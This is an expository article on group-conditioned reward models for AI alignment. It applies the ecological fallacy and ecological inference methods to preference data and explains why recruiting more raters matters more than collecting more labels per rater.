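# Group Values or Individual Raters: The Ecological Fallacy in Group-Conditioned Reward Models

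## What group-conditioned reward models and the ecological fallacy are

A reward model scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human judgements and use its scores to train the system or to pick the best of several answers. A group-conditioned reward model also takes in a group label, such as "women over 60" or "Brazilian", and its scores differ from group to group. The developer intends each score to reflect how members of that group would judge the answer. Some developers instead train a separate model for each group, which has much the same effect.

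The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a fact about a group's average must also hold for the people in the group. Social scientists have known about it for most of a century. The name comes from studies that compared places, such as counties or states, to learn about the people living in them. This mistake is easy to make with group-conditioned reward models. The reverse mistake is easy too, because so few people may have supplied a group's labels that the model has learned their personal habits rather than anything about the group.

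### How a reward model learns from choices

Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between two things. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short film clips of an AI agent's behaviour and marked the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with text for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the choices and used its scores to train the language model. People who make these judgements are called raters here, though they are also known as annotators or labelers.

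Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The common one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that the rater prefers y₁. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, and to 0.88 if y₁ scores two points higher. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

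The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard training procedure. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, the model scores the answer that the rater chose and the answer that the rater rejected, and a loss function measures how badly the two scores fit the choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

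The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other answer and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which is equivalent to finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also has no term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only score differences matter, and choices are independent across pairs, with "no annotator effects". It adds that practice often violates these assumptions. The last assumption matters most here because, under it, a thousand choices by one person count exactly as much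 as one choice from each of a thousand people.

### Adding the group label

To condition the model on a group, developers add a label g to the score:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, g) = σ( r(x, y₁, g) − r(x, y₂, g) )

Each training record then needs a group label as well as a choice. In *PAFO* (2026), a method for making reward models work fairly across groups, a record consists of the prompt, the user's history, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and the user's group. PAFO trains a specialised model for the minority group, while other designs feed the label into one shared model. Either approach can keep the original loss function.

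A group label changes the model's predicted choices only when it changes the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose older raters like every answer more than younger raters do, by the same small amount. Pairwise choices could not reveal this, because the extra liking cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For the same reason, a score of 3.1 under the label "men" and 2.4 under "women" does not mean that men like the answer more. Only the gap between two answers can be compared across labels.

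A harder ambiguity is what the probability describes. Suppose the model's output for some group is 0.7 in favour of the first answer. This could mean that 70% of the members firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other, or that every member is torn and would pick the first answer seven times out of ten. The formula gives 0.7 in both cases, and data with one choice per person cannot distinguish them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to serve a particular member of the group, because giving everyone the first answer in the divided group would leave three people in ten with an answer they reliably dislike.

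### Why pluralistic alignment wants such models

A reward model without a group label has to fit one set of scores to all raters. If half of them pick the first of two answers 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the pooled choices split evenly, so the model fits best when it gives both answers the same score. Equal scores would describe a rater with no preference, but every rater in this example prefers one of the answers.

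With more than two answers, a reward model can favour one answer even when most raters prefer another. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, builds on a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which it describes as showing that Bradley-Terry learning aggregates preferences by Borda count when they depend on something the model does not observe. Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B comes first although 60 raters prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranked first, A wins by 60 to 40. A single reward learned from the judgements of many cultures could end up representing a rule that none of those cultures holds.

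*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore compares this kind of learning to a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody has openly chosen for weighing people's interests against each other. One response is to model the differences without naming them, as *MiCRo* (2025) does by treating the data as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden subpopulation. Group-conditioned models instead name the subpopulations in advance, usually by demographic attributes.

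Pluralistic alignment is the broader effort to make AI systems reflect differing human values instead of a single average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that training on average preferences treats human variation as noise when it is really signal. They define three forms that pluralism in a model can take:

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
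- **Steerable pluralism**: given an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a population, the model produces an answer that faithfully reflects it.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a specified population would give it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the differences by asking whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would base its answer on that priority. A distributional model would match the shares of the population holding each view, say 50%, 30% and 20%. They write the distributional target as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M is the model, H the humans and g the reference group, and they point out that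 P_H is itself an uncertain estimate.

Reward models are most closely connected to steering. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that reward models tuned to particular attributes could measure how faithfully an answer reflects each one. For distributional pluralism, a group-conditioned reward model offers less. It estimates how a group's choices would split between two answers, and that estimate carries the same ambiguity about divided and torn groups. For Overton pluralism, the model can help only indirectly. A developer might collect the answers that score well with at least one group, but that would cover the range between groups and could miss the range within each.

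Reward models are conditioned on groups rather than individuals largely because modeling individuals takes more data. Sorensen and colleagues also describe "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which model each member of a chosen panel separately and then combine the panel's scores using an explicit welfare function, anything from a plain average to a rule that considers only the worst-off juror. They see the amount of data needed to estimate each juror's preferences as the main drawback, and one remedy they offer is to group jurors by salient characteristics such as nationality. A group label therefore often substitutes for individual data that nobody has collected. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes risk stereotyping people or "flattening" their perspectives, a concern close to one that sociologists had already worked out with census tables.

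### Robinson's census tables

When Robinson published *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* in 1950, sociologists who had no data on individuals commonly correlated percentages for areas to learn how two properties of people were related. Robinson asked whether these area-level correlations could replace correlations across individuals.

His best-known case concerns birthplace and literacy in the 1930 United States census, for people aged ten and over. Of 13.2 million foreign-born people, 1.3 million were illiterate, or 9.9%. Of 84.1 million native-born people, 2.6 million were illiterate, or 3.1%. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was therefore positive, though small, at .118. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people. That correlation was −.526. Across the Census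 Bureau's nine large regional divisions it was −.619. Anyone with only the area figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives, the reverse of the truth. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected state figure is −.46, which leaves his point intact.)

The sign flips because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. A made-up pair of states shows the mechanics:

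| | Foreign-born | Illiterate among them | Native-born | Illiterate among them | Illiterate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 | 4 (13%) | 70 | 1 (1%) | 5% |
| State B | 5 | 2 (40%) | 95 | 13 (14%) | 15% |

In both states the foreign-born are more often illiterate, yet the state with more foreign-born people has less illiteracy. Someone who knows only that State A has 30 foreign-born and 5 illiterate residents cannot tell whether all, some or none of those five are foreign-born. Robinson's central argument was that area percentages depend only on the totals, while the individual correlation depends on the cells inside the table, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals.

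Even when the sign comes out right, the size can be badly off. Robinson's other case was race and illiteracy, where the individual correlation was .203. Across states it was .773, and across the nine divisions .946. His equation for the relation between the levels explains why. Rearranged, it reads:

r = a·b·E + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·W

where r is the correlation across all individuals, E is the correlation between area averages, W is the average correlation among people within the same area, and a and b measure how strongly each property clusters by area, from 0 to 1. If both clusterings are 0.2, then a·b is 0.04, and a spectacular correlation of .9 between areas contributes less than .04 to the correlation between individuals. Nearly everything depends on W, which area data do not contain. Robinson's verdict on whether correlations between areas can validly substitute for correlations between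 individuals was "They cannot."

Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an account by Hubert and Wainer that credits the name "ecological fallacy" to Selvin in 1958, not to Robinson, and traces the idea back before Robinson, at least to an article by Thorndike in 1939. After Robinson, statisticians went on to develop ecological inference, which *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) defines as estimating conditional means when only marginal means from aggregate data are available.

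The gap between totals and cells also applies to AI models that represent groups. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the overall population rate of 0.5 exactly.

### Three errors behind one sentence

A claim such as "older people prefer blunt answers", based on a reward model's scores, can go wrong in three ways, and fixing one problem may not help with the others.

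The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what a person is like from facts about their group. Trochim's *Two Research Fallacies* gives the example of a school class with the highest average maths score in its district. Someone meets a girl from that class and assumes she is very good at maths, but she could be its weakest pupil. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text labelling in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They note that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, without this being true of every white rater. Robinson's sociologists had no individual data, whereas the developer of a reward model starts with individual choices and pools them under a group label. The fallacy occurs when someone then applies the group's score to a member, and it can occur even if the score is an accurate average. Orlikowski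 and colleagues accept that group attributes can serve as a base rate, a starting guess about a person that better evidence should override. The guess will usually be right if the group is nearly unanimous, but the average alone does not show whether it is.

In rater memorisation, the model generalises from a few people to their whole group. This is a sampling failure, related to what Trochim calls the "exception fallacy", in which a man sees one woman make a driving mistake and concludes that women are terrible drivers. A reward model can make a similar mistake on a large scale because its loss counts choices rather than people. If 40 raters, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, are sorted by four attributes with two values each, there are 16 attribute profiles, with two or three people in each if they are spread evenly. Each person may supply thousands of choices, so the data look plentiful.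 But in a profile with a single rater, the group label and the rater's identity are the same variable, and more labels from that rater cannot separate them.

A developer erases disagreement within a group by turning many judgements into one. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges this in its training data, which keep a group's most common answer (even if fewer than half the members chose it) and reject all the others, including answers that a large minority chose. This is an error even if no one draws a conclusion about any individual, and surveying every member of the group would not prevent it, because the resulting data would still hide the fact that the group was divided. The field as a whole may be overlooking this problem. In a review of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found nine works that steer a model towards a demographic subgroup and five that match a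 subgroup's distribution of answers, but none that met their criteria for covering the range of views within a subgroup. They regard demographic attributes as useful for defining and auditing a reference population, but caution against assuming that each group has a canonical viewpoint.

An invented example shows all three errors. A company wants its assistant to answer questions about serious illness in a way that suits people over 65. It hires three raters of that age, who each compare the same 2,000 pairs of answers, one blunt and one gentle. Two are retired nurses who almost always choose the blunt answer, while the third rater almost always chooses the gentle one. The company keeps the majority choice for each pair, so the third rater's views disappear from the data (erased disagreement). The trained model gives blunt answers much higher scores under the label "over 65", and the company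 announces that older people value bluntness, but it has measured only the two nurses' preferences (rater memorisation). The assistant then gives Ruth, who is 71, a blunt prognosis because of her age (the ecological fallacy).

Now suppose the company asks 1,000 randomly chosen people over 65, and 600 of them prefer the blunt answer. Rater memorisation is no longer the problem. But if the company keeps only the majority choice, it discards the other 400 people's choices, and training pushes the model towards certainty. If it keeps every choice, the gap between the two scores settles at about 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 and so preserves the split. The company still does not know which answer to give Ruth, because she may be one of the 400. To find out, it would have to ask her or look at choices she has made herself.

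## Deciding what the model is claimed to have learned

The company that asked 1,000 people over 65 about blunt and gentle answers could claim that its reward model predicts any of four things: the average choice of the people it asked, the average choice of people over 65, how people over 65 split between the two kinds of answer, or what Ruth wants. Data that support one of these claims may be useless for the others. Wu and Bodhwani argue that pluralistic alignment becomes more precise when developers state how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success. Those decisions determine what evidence a claim needs. For whose judgements to use, they list whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups, so their scheme doesn't cover a claim about Ruth.

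### Four claims and the data they need

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim about | What the company would be saying | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The average of these raters | "The people we asked chose the blunt answer 60% of the time" | Their own choices, on prompts like those the model will meet |
| The average of the group | "People over 65 would choose it 60% of the time" | Choices from many people, sampled from the group |
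| The distribution of views in the group | "60% firmly want bluntness and 40% firmly want gentleness" | Several choices from each of many members |
| An individual member | "Ruth wants the blunt answer" | Ruth's own choices, or evidence that the group is nearly unanimous |

Three raters are enough to support a claim about the average of those three raters. The model still has to predict their choices on new prompts, but the raters don't have to represent anyone else. A claim this narrow may be enough for a developer who wants to imitate a trusted panel of doctors.

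For a claim about the group average, the number of people matters more than the number of labels. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen members prefer the blunt answer, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, but if two of three do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Sampling also matters, because a thousand pensioners who label text for money online may differ from pensioners in general. The company would have to correct for that or argue that it makes no difference.

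A 60% average could still come from either a divided group or an undecided one. The company could tell them apart by giving each person ten comparisons of the same kind. In a divided group, about 600 people would pick the blunt answer nearly every time and 400 would almost never pick it. If everyone were undecided, with a 60% chance of picking it each time, about nine people in ten would pick it four to eight times.

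A guess about Ruth's preference based on her age would be wrong for 40% of people like her under a firm 60:40 split, and for 5% under a 95:5 split. This claim about Ruth herself is the strongest of the claims, but only because the model infers it from a group label, and it may be the easiest to check, since the company could ask her.

All of this assumes that the developer knows which group each choice came from. Without that information, the developer has to infer even the group average from totals, which is the problem political scientists face when they study voting by secret ballot.

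### What totals alone can show

Suppose a pool of 100 raters contains 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. 58 raters prefer answer 1, but nobody recorded who they were. Even if all 40 members of B were among the 58, the other 18 would be from A, so at least 18 of A's 60 members (30%) prefer answer 1. At most, all 58 are from A, which is 97% of its members. The 58 could include none of B's members or all 40, so B's bounds are 0% and 100%.

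Duncan and Davis introduced this method of bounds in 1953. If x is a group's share of the pool and y is the share of all raters who prefer answer 1, the group's rate must lie between

max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x)  and  min(1, y / x)

The bounds need no assumptions about how people behave, and they are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. There were 382,252 white women and 27,601 nonwhite women, and 33,674 of these women worked in domestic service. These totals alone imply that between 1.6% and 8.8% of the white women were in domestic service, while the range for the nonwhite women was 0% to 100%. As with the two groups of raters, the bounds are tighter for the larger group.

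The two groups' rates also constrain each other. In the example pool, writing a for A's rate and b for B's,

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.58,  so  b = 1.45 − 1.5a

Each extra percentage point for A means 1.5 fewer for B. A could be at 70% and B at 40%, or A at 50% and B at 70%. Both pairs fit the totals, but the group that likes answer 1 more is A in the first pair and B in the second.

Collecting more pools does not remove the ambiguity. Cho and Manski point out that each new voting precinct adds one equation and two unknowns. They call this an identification problem, meaning that it comes from the kind of data available, so a larger sample does not solve it.

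Keeping the pools separate can still narrow the bounds. Suppose a second pool of 100 raters has 20 people from A, and 46 of the 100 prefer answer 1. Together, the pools have 80 people from A and 104 people who prefer answer 1, and these totals allow any rate for A from 0% to 100%. Calculating the bounds for each pool and then adding them gives 22.5% to 97.5%. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, makes the same point about precincts and districts, and blames some of the bounds' reputation for uselessness on researchers who calculated them from district totals.

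### Goodman's regression and the assumption behind it

To get a single figure for each group, a researcher has to assume something. The usual method comes from Goodman, also in 1953. It assumes that a group behaves the same way everywhere, apart from random variation, so that A's rate is the same in both pools and so is B's. Researchers call this the constancy assumption. It leaves two equations with two unknowns:

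0.6a + 0.4b = 0.58
0.2a + 0.8b = 0.46

The solution is a = 0.70 and b = 0.40, so 70% of A and 40% of B prefer answer 1. With many pools, the method fits a straight line to the pools' totals and extends it to where a pool would be all A or all B. The line's heights at those two points are the estimates for A and B.

The same totals also fit two pools in which A and B do not differ at all. In the first pool, 58% of each group could prefer answer 1, and in the second 46%, perhaps because the developer recruited the pools in different cities or gave them different instructions. Over both pools together, 55% of A and 50% of B would then prefer answer 1, because a larger share of A's members were in the first pool. Goodman's 30-point gap between the groups would shrink to five points, all due to the difference between the pools.

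Goodman himself warned that regressions on area totals cannot in general replace the study of individuals, except "in very special circumstances". The method still became standard in American voting rights cases, where courts want to know whether ethnic groups vote differently. It can produce impossible numbers. King describes a 1994 Ohio trial at which an expert witness reported that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had supported the Democratic candidate. Of the witness's 23 estimates for various districts and years, 13 were above 100%.

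Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, attacked the assumption. They had worked for Los Angeles County's lawyers in a suit over whether its electoral districts split up the Hispanic vote. The plaintiffs had used Goodman's regression to show polarised voting, and it put Hispanic support for one candidate at 231%. Freedman and colleagues responded with a "neighborhood model", which assumes that Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters within a precinct vote alike. The version of the example with no difference between A and B rests on the same assumption.

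In its linear form, the neighbourhood model fits the same line to the same data as Goodman's regression, but the line has a different interpretation. Freedman and colleagues applied both models to a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 non-Hispanic registered voters in the 1982 primary for sheriff, in which Feliciano was the main Hispanic candidate. Both predicted 42.5 votes for him (he actually got 40). Goodman's regression attributed 9.2 of the predicted votes to Hispanic voters, and the neighbourhood model attributed 4.25. No one could tell from the precinct's totals which was right.

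The estimates of party registration could be checked against the true figures. Among registered voters, 66.8% of Hispanics and 53.5% of non-Hispanics were Democrats, a gap of about 13 points. Goodman's regression estimated a gap of 30 points, more than twice the true one, and the neighbourhood model estimated 6.5, about half. The neighbourhood model came closer for both groups. Regression overstated the gap because both Hispanics and non-Hispanics were more likely to be Democrats in heavily Hispanic precincts. Ansolabehere and Rivers derive formulas for such errors in *Bias in Ecological Regression*. They find that regression tends to exaggerate polarisation when members of a group are more united in places where the group is concentrated and polarisation is higher in more homogeneous places.

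Something similar could easily happen with raters. Older people recruited through a retirement community might answer differently from older people on a general labelling platform, and a regression across the two pools would treat some of the effect of recruitment as an effect of age.

### King's method and the dispute over it

In his 1997 book, King tried to learn more from the totals by combining the bounds with a statistical model. His method starts from each precinct's line of possible rates, such as b = 1.45 − 1.5a for the first pool, which must contain the true pair of rates. King assumes that the true pairs for all precincts cluster around a single centre, following a two-dimensional bell curve cut off at 0% and 100%. The method estimates the cluster's centre and spread from all the precincts at once, then gives more weight to the part of each precinct's line closest to the centre.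 The estimates therefore stay within the bounds, which rules out impossible rates such as 109%.

King's basic model improves on Goodman's by letting rates vary from place to place. But it also assumes that a group's average rate does not depend on the group's share of the local population, and that precincts are independent of one another given their group shares. The first assumption failed for party registration in Los Angeles. King argued that his method is usually accurate even when this assumption is false, and he offered diagnostics and extensions for cases where it is inaccurate. He also tested the method with more than 16,000 comparisons between estimates and known true values. By his count, the earlier literature contained only 49 such comparisons.

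King objected that the neighbourhood model assumes an answer to the question in dispute and contradicts decades of survey evidence on race and voting. He also pointed out that its assumption generally fails when boundaries are redrawn. In the two pools, for example, if A and B agree within each pool, at 58% and 46%, merging the pools puts A at 55% and B at 50%. This is a good argument against believing the neighbourhood model, but it does little to defend the constancy assumption, whose weakness Freedman and colleagues had introduced their model to show.

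In a 1998 review, *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts ran King's method on data with known answers. They reported that its estimates were far from the truth and its diagnostics were unreliable. The estimates were similar to those from Goodman's regression, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that they had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. The reviewers answered in *Rejoinder to King*, reprinted in 2009, that the method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that its diagnostics do not distinguish the two cases.

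That last criticism matters most in practice, since researchers who need ecological inference don't have the true answers to check against. Cho and Manski largely side with the critics. They report that King's estimates and stated margins of error become unreliable when the method's assumptions fail, and that in simulations it almost always gives nearly the same estimates as ordinary regression. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) replies to Freedman, arguing that regression can test the neighbourhood model if each group's rates vary randomly between places, but this replaces one assumption with another. King later co-wrote *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, which allows a group's rate to change with its local share and reports bounds instead of single figures. It uses 8,430 datasets with known answers to study how well this works.

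Freedman and colleagues concluded in 1990 that surveys were a better approach than any of the models, because surveys start with individuals. Developers of reward models can follow that advice more easily than political scientists can, because raters do not vote by secret ballot. A developer can usually ask for each rater's group, with consent, and store it with the rater's choice.

### When preference data have this problem

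The problem arises in its original form when a dataset contains pooled labels without the raters' identities. A contractor might deliver the share of raters who preferred each answer and report that 60% of the raters were women. This is the same kind of information as a precinct's vote count and census table. If the contractor delivers only the majority's choice, the bounds are even wider because the share is missing too.

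Standard training makes the loss easy to overlook because, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) observes, it often treats disagreement as random variation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one and includes checks for whether an unrecorded factor is affecting the choices. From a positive check, the developer would learn that raters differ for an unrecorded reason, but not that the reason was age or which answer older raters preferred.

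A less obvious case involves combinations of attributes. Suppose a report on 100 raters gives results by gender and by age, but not by both. There are 25 older women, 25 older men, 25 younger women and 25 younger men. Answer 1 appeals to 60% of the women and 40% of the men, and to 60% of the older raters and 40% of the younger ones. It is tempting to conclude that older women must like it especially. If being older adds the same amount for women as for men, 70% of them do. But the averages also fit these two patterns:

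| | Older women | Older men | Younger women | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pattern 2 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The figure for older women could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A reward model that adds a learned adjustment for "woman" to one for "over 60" assumes it is 70%. Adding single-attribute effects plays the same role as the constancy assumption in Goodman's regression.

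Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, studies a harder version, in which the researcher does not know how many people have each combination of attributes. Her example uses the pass rate in a standardised exam and the share of students with each attribute in each Rhode Island school district. The bounds on the differences in pass rates between kinds of student were very wide, and assuming that pass rates move in a known direction with certain attributes narrowed them only slightly. The data contradicted the assumption that each kind of student has the same pass rate in every district, so totals can sometimes refute a strong assumption even though they can't prove one.

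The problem does not arise in this form when every label carries its rater's group, because the developer can count the choices of A's 60 members directly. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) keeps each comparison attached to the party it came from. It estimates each party's preferences first and treats how to combine them as a separate, moral choice. For combinations of attributes, each label needs the rater's whole attribute profile, because separate averages for each attribute are not enough.

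Group labels restore only the link between choices and groups, so a poor sample of A remains a poor sample.

### Pooled preferences that no amount of data can separate

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the identification problem to reward models. It argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, no number of pooled comparisons is enough to determine both the mix of subgroups and what each one prefers. A reward model could fit the pooled data well and still be systematically wrong about every subgroup.

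The paper supports this with a simulation based on the Bradley-Terry model. Two artificial subgroups judge answers by five attributes, with opposite preferences on each. A single reward model trained on their pooled choices gives almost no weight to any attribute. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the pooled preferences but between 0.06 and 0.07 within the subgroups, about eight times as large. If these errors refer to predicted probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the pool and 25 for a subgroup. In another experiment, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups start with the same preferences and gradually diverge.

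The simulation shows that a model can fit well overall and still make large errors, so developers should not offer overall accuracy as evidence about groups. It is weaker support for the paper's main argument, that no method could recover the subgroups from pooled data. The errors come from fitting a single reward to two opposed subgroups, and they would occur even if every label in the training data named its subgroup.

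A little algebra makes that argument better than the simulation does. Let z be the gap between two answers' scores for one kind of rater, so that this rater picks the first answer with probability σ(z). Suppose 60% of raters are of this kind and the other 40% have exactly opposite preferences. The share of all raters picking the first answer is

0.6σ(z) + 0.4σ(−z) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z)

Now suppose instead that only 20% of raters are of this kind and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random:

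0.2σ(z) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z)

The shares are identical for every possible pair of answers, so even with millions of pooled choices, we could not tell a population whose members strongly disagree from one whose members mostly don't care.

The developer cannot tell these two populations apart because the data don't show which choices came from the same rater. If they did, the populations would soon look different, because people with opposed preferences choose consistently and people who pick at random do not. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram et al., 2026) shows that preferences among three or more answers can also identify hidden types of rater, even where choices between two cannot. These types need not match any demographic group, so a claim about women or people over 65 would still need demographic labels.

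How much this matters in practice depends on how far real groups disagree, and a simulation with invented groups cannot answer that. The ratio of 1.08 for subgroups with the same preferences suggests that there may be little to hide when groups mostly agree. The position paper's practical proposal does not depend on the size of the effect. It asks papers on pluralistic alignment to disclose four things:

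- **Subgroup composition**: which subgroups the raters belong to, and in what proportions.
- **Within-subgroup posteriors**: what the analysis concludes about each subgroup's preferences, including how uncertain it is.
- **The identification gap**: how much the pooled data leave undetermined about the subgroups.
- **Prior sensitivity**: how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about the mixture of subgroups.

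For the first pool of 100 raters, such a disclosure might report a composition of 60% A and 40% B. It could express the identification gap as bounds, which span 67 percentage points for A and the full 100 for B. With the second pool added, the estimates for A and B in the first pool are 70% and 40% if each group behaves the same way in both pools, and 58% each if the groups agree within a pool. The 30-point difference depends on the first of these assumptions, so a company that published only that difference would be reporting its assumption as a finding.

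## Collecting preference data that can show a group difference

Even when every choice is labeled with the rater's group, what a comparison between two groups can show depends on how many people took part, how they could answer, what they judged and where the developer recruited them.

### Why more raters help more than more labels

Suppose a company wants to know whether people over 65 rate blunt answers higher than people under 40 do. It recruits n raters from each group, and every rater scores the same m answers. Members of a group differ from one another, so their personal averages spread out, with standard deviation s. Each rater's labels also vary around that rater's own average, with standard deviation e, even after allowing for differences between the answers that everyone notices. The variance of the difference between the two group means is then

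2( s²/n + e²/(nm) )

The factor of 2 accounts for the error in each group's mean. Extra labels per rater shrink only the second term. Reducing the first requires more raters, because a hundred labels from someone who hates bluntness measure that person's taste precisely but add no information about anyone else.

Take s = 0.5, e = 1 and a true gap of 0.2 between the groups, and let the company buy 1,000 labels per group. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap) depends heavily on how it spreads them:

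| Design or analysis | Standard error | True gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, 100 labels each | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 100 raters, 10 labels each | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 labels treated as independent | 0.05 | 4.0 |

Researchers usually call a gap significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. With ten raters per group, a measured gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, but an analyst who treats the labels as independent would report it as overwhelming evidence. Even if the two age groups had identical tastes, ten raters per group would produce chance gaps of around 0.23. The analyst would count any gap above 0.1 as significant, and so would report a nonexistent difference about two times in three.

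Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%. Avoiding it requires keeping each rater's labels together in the analysis. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) does this by shuffling whole demographic profiles among raters and counting how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. This works only if the dataset has a persistent identifier for each rater, which public datasets often omit.

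Medical and education researchers meet the same problem when they randomise whole clinics or classes. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here each rater is a cluster, and the ICC is s²/(s² + e²) = 0.2. With 100 labels per rater, the design effect is 20.8, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. With ten labels per rater, the design effect is 2.8, and 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 357 independent ones.

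### How many raters to recruit

Ten raters per group can't reliably detect this gap however long they work. Even with unlimited labels, the standard error would stay at 0.22, which is larger than the gap itself. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, make the general point that a trial with few clusters may be unable to reach 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives these requirements for 80% power:

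| Labels per rater | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 | 491 |
| 10 | 138 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 103 | 10,300 |
| Unlimited | 99 | Unlimited |

The design with 100 raters and ten labels each therefore falls somewhat short. It would detect the gap about two times in three.

Collecting one label per person uses the fewest labels, but finding and screening people also costs money. If recruiting a rater costs C times as much as one label, the cheapest design has about (e/s)√C labels per rater. In the example, e/s is 2, so if recruiting a rater costs as much as 25 labels, the company would collect ten labels from each rater. It would need a pilot study to estimate s and e for its task. Guittet and colleagues warn that underestimating the ICC when planning a trial can leave it seriously underpowered.

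The formula treats the m answers as fixed. If all of them concern cancer, the company can't conclude much about bluntness in general, because the gap between the groups might be larger or smaller on other subjects. To make a claim about new prompts, the company needs data from many prompts as well as many people.

Similar calculations appear in studies that use human ratings to compare two AI models. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled existing datasets, either drawing new raters for each item or keeping the same raters across items. On one dataset with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored the link between a rater's labels and 0.045 when they accounted for it. On another, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the link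 raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that, on one measure, even 1,000 items were not enough without at least 25 raters per item.

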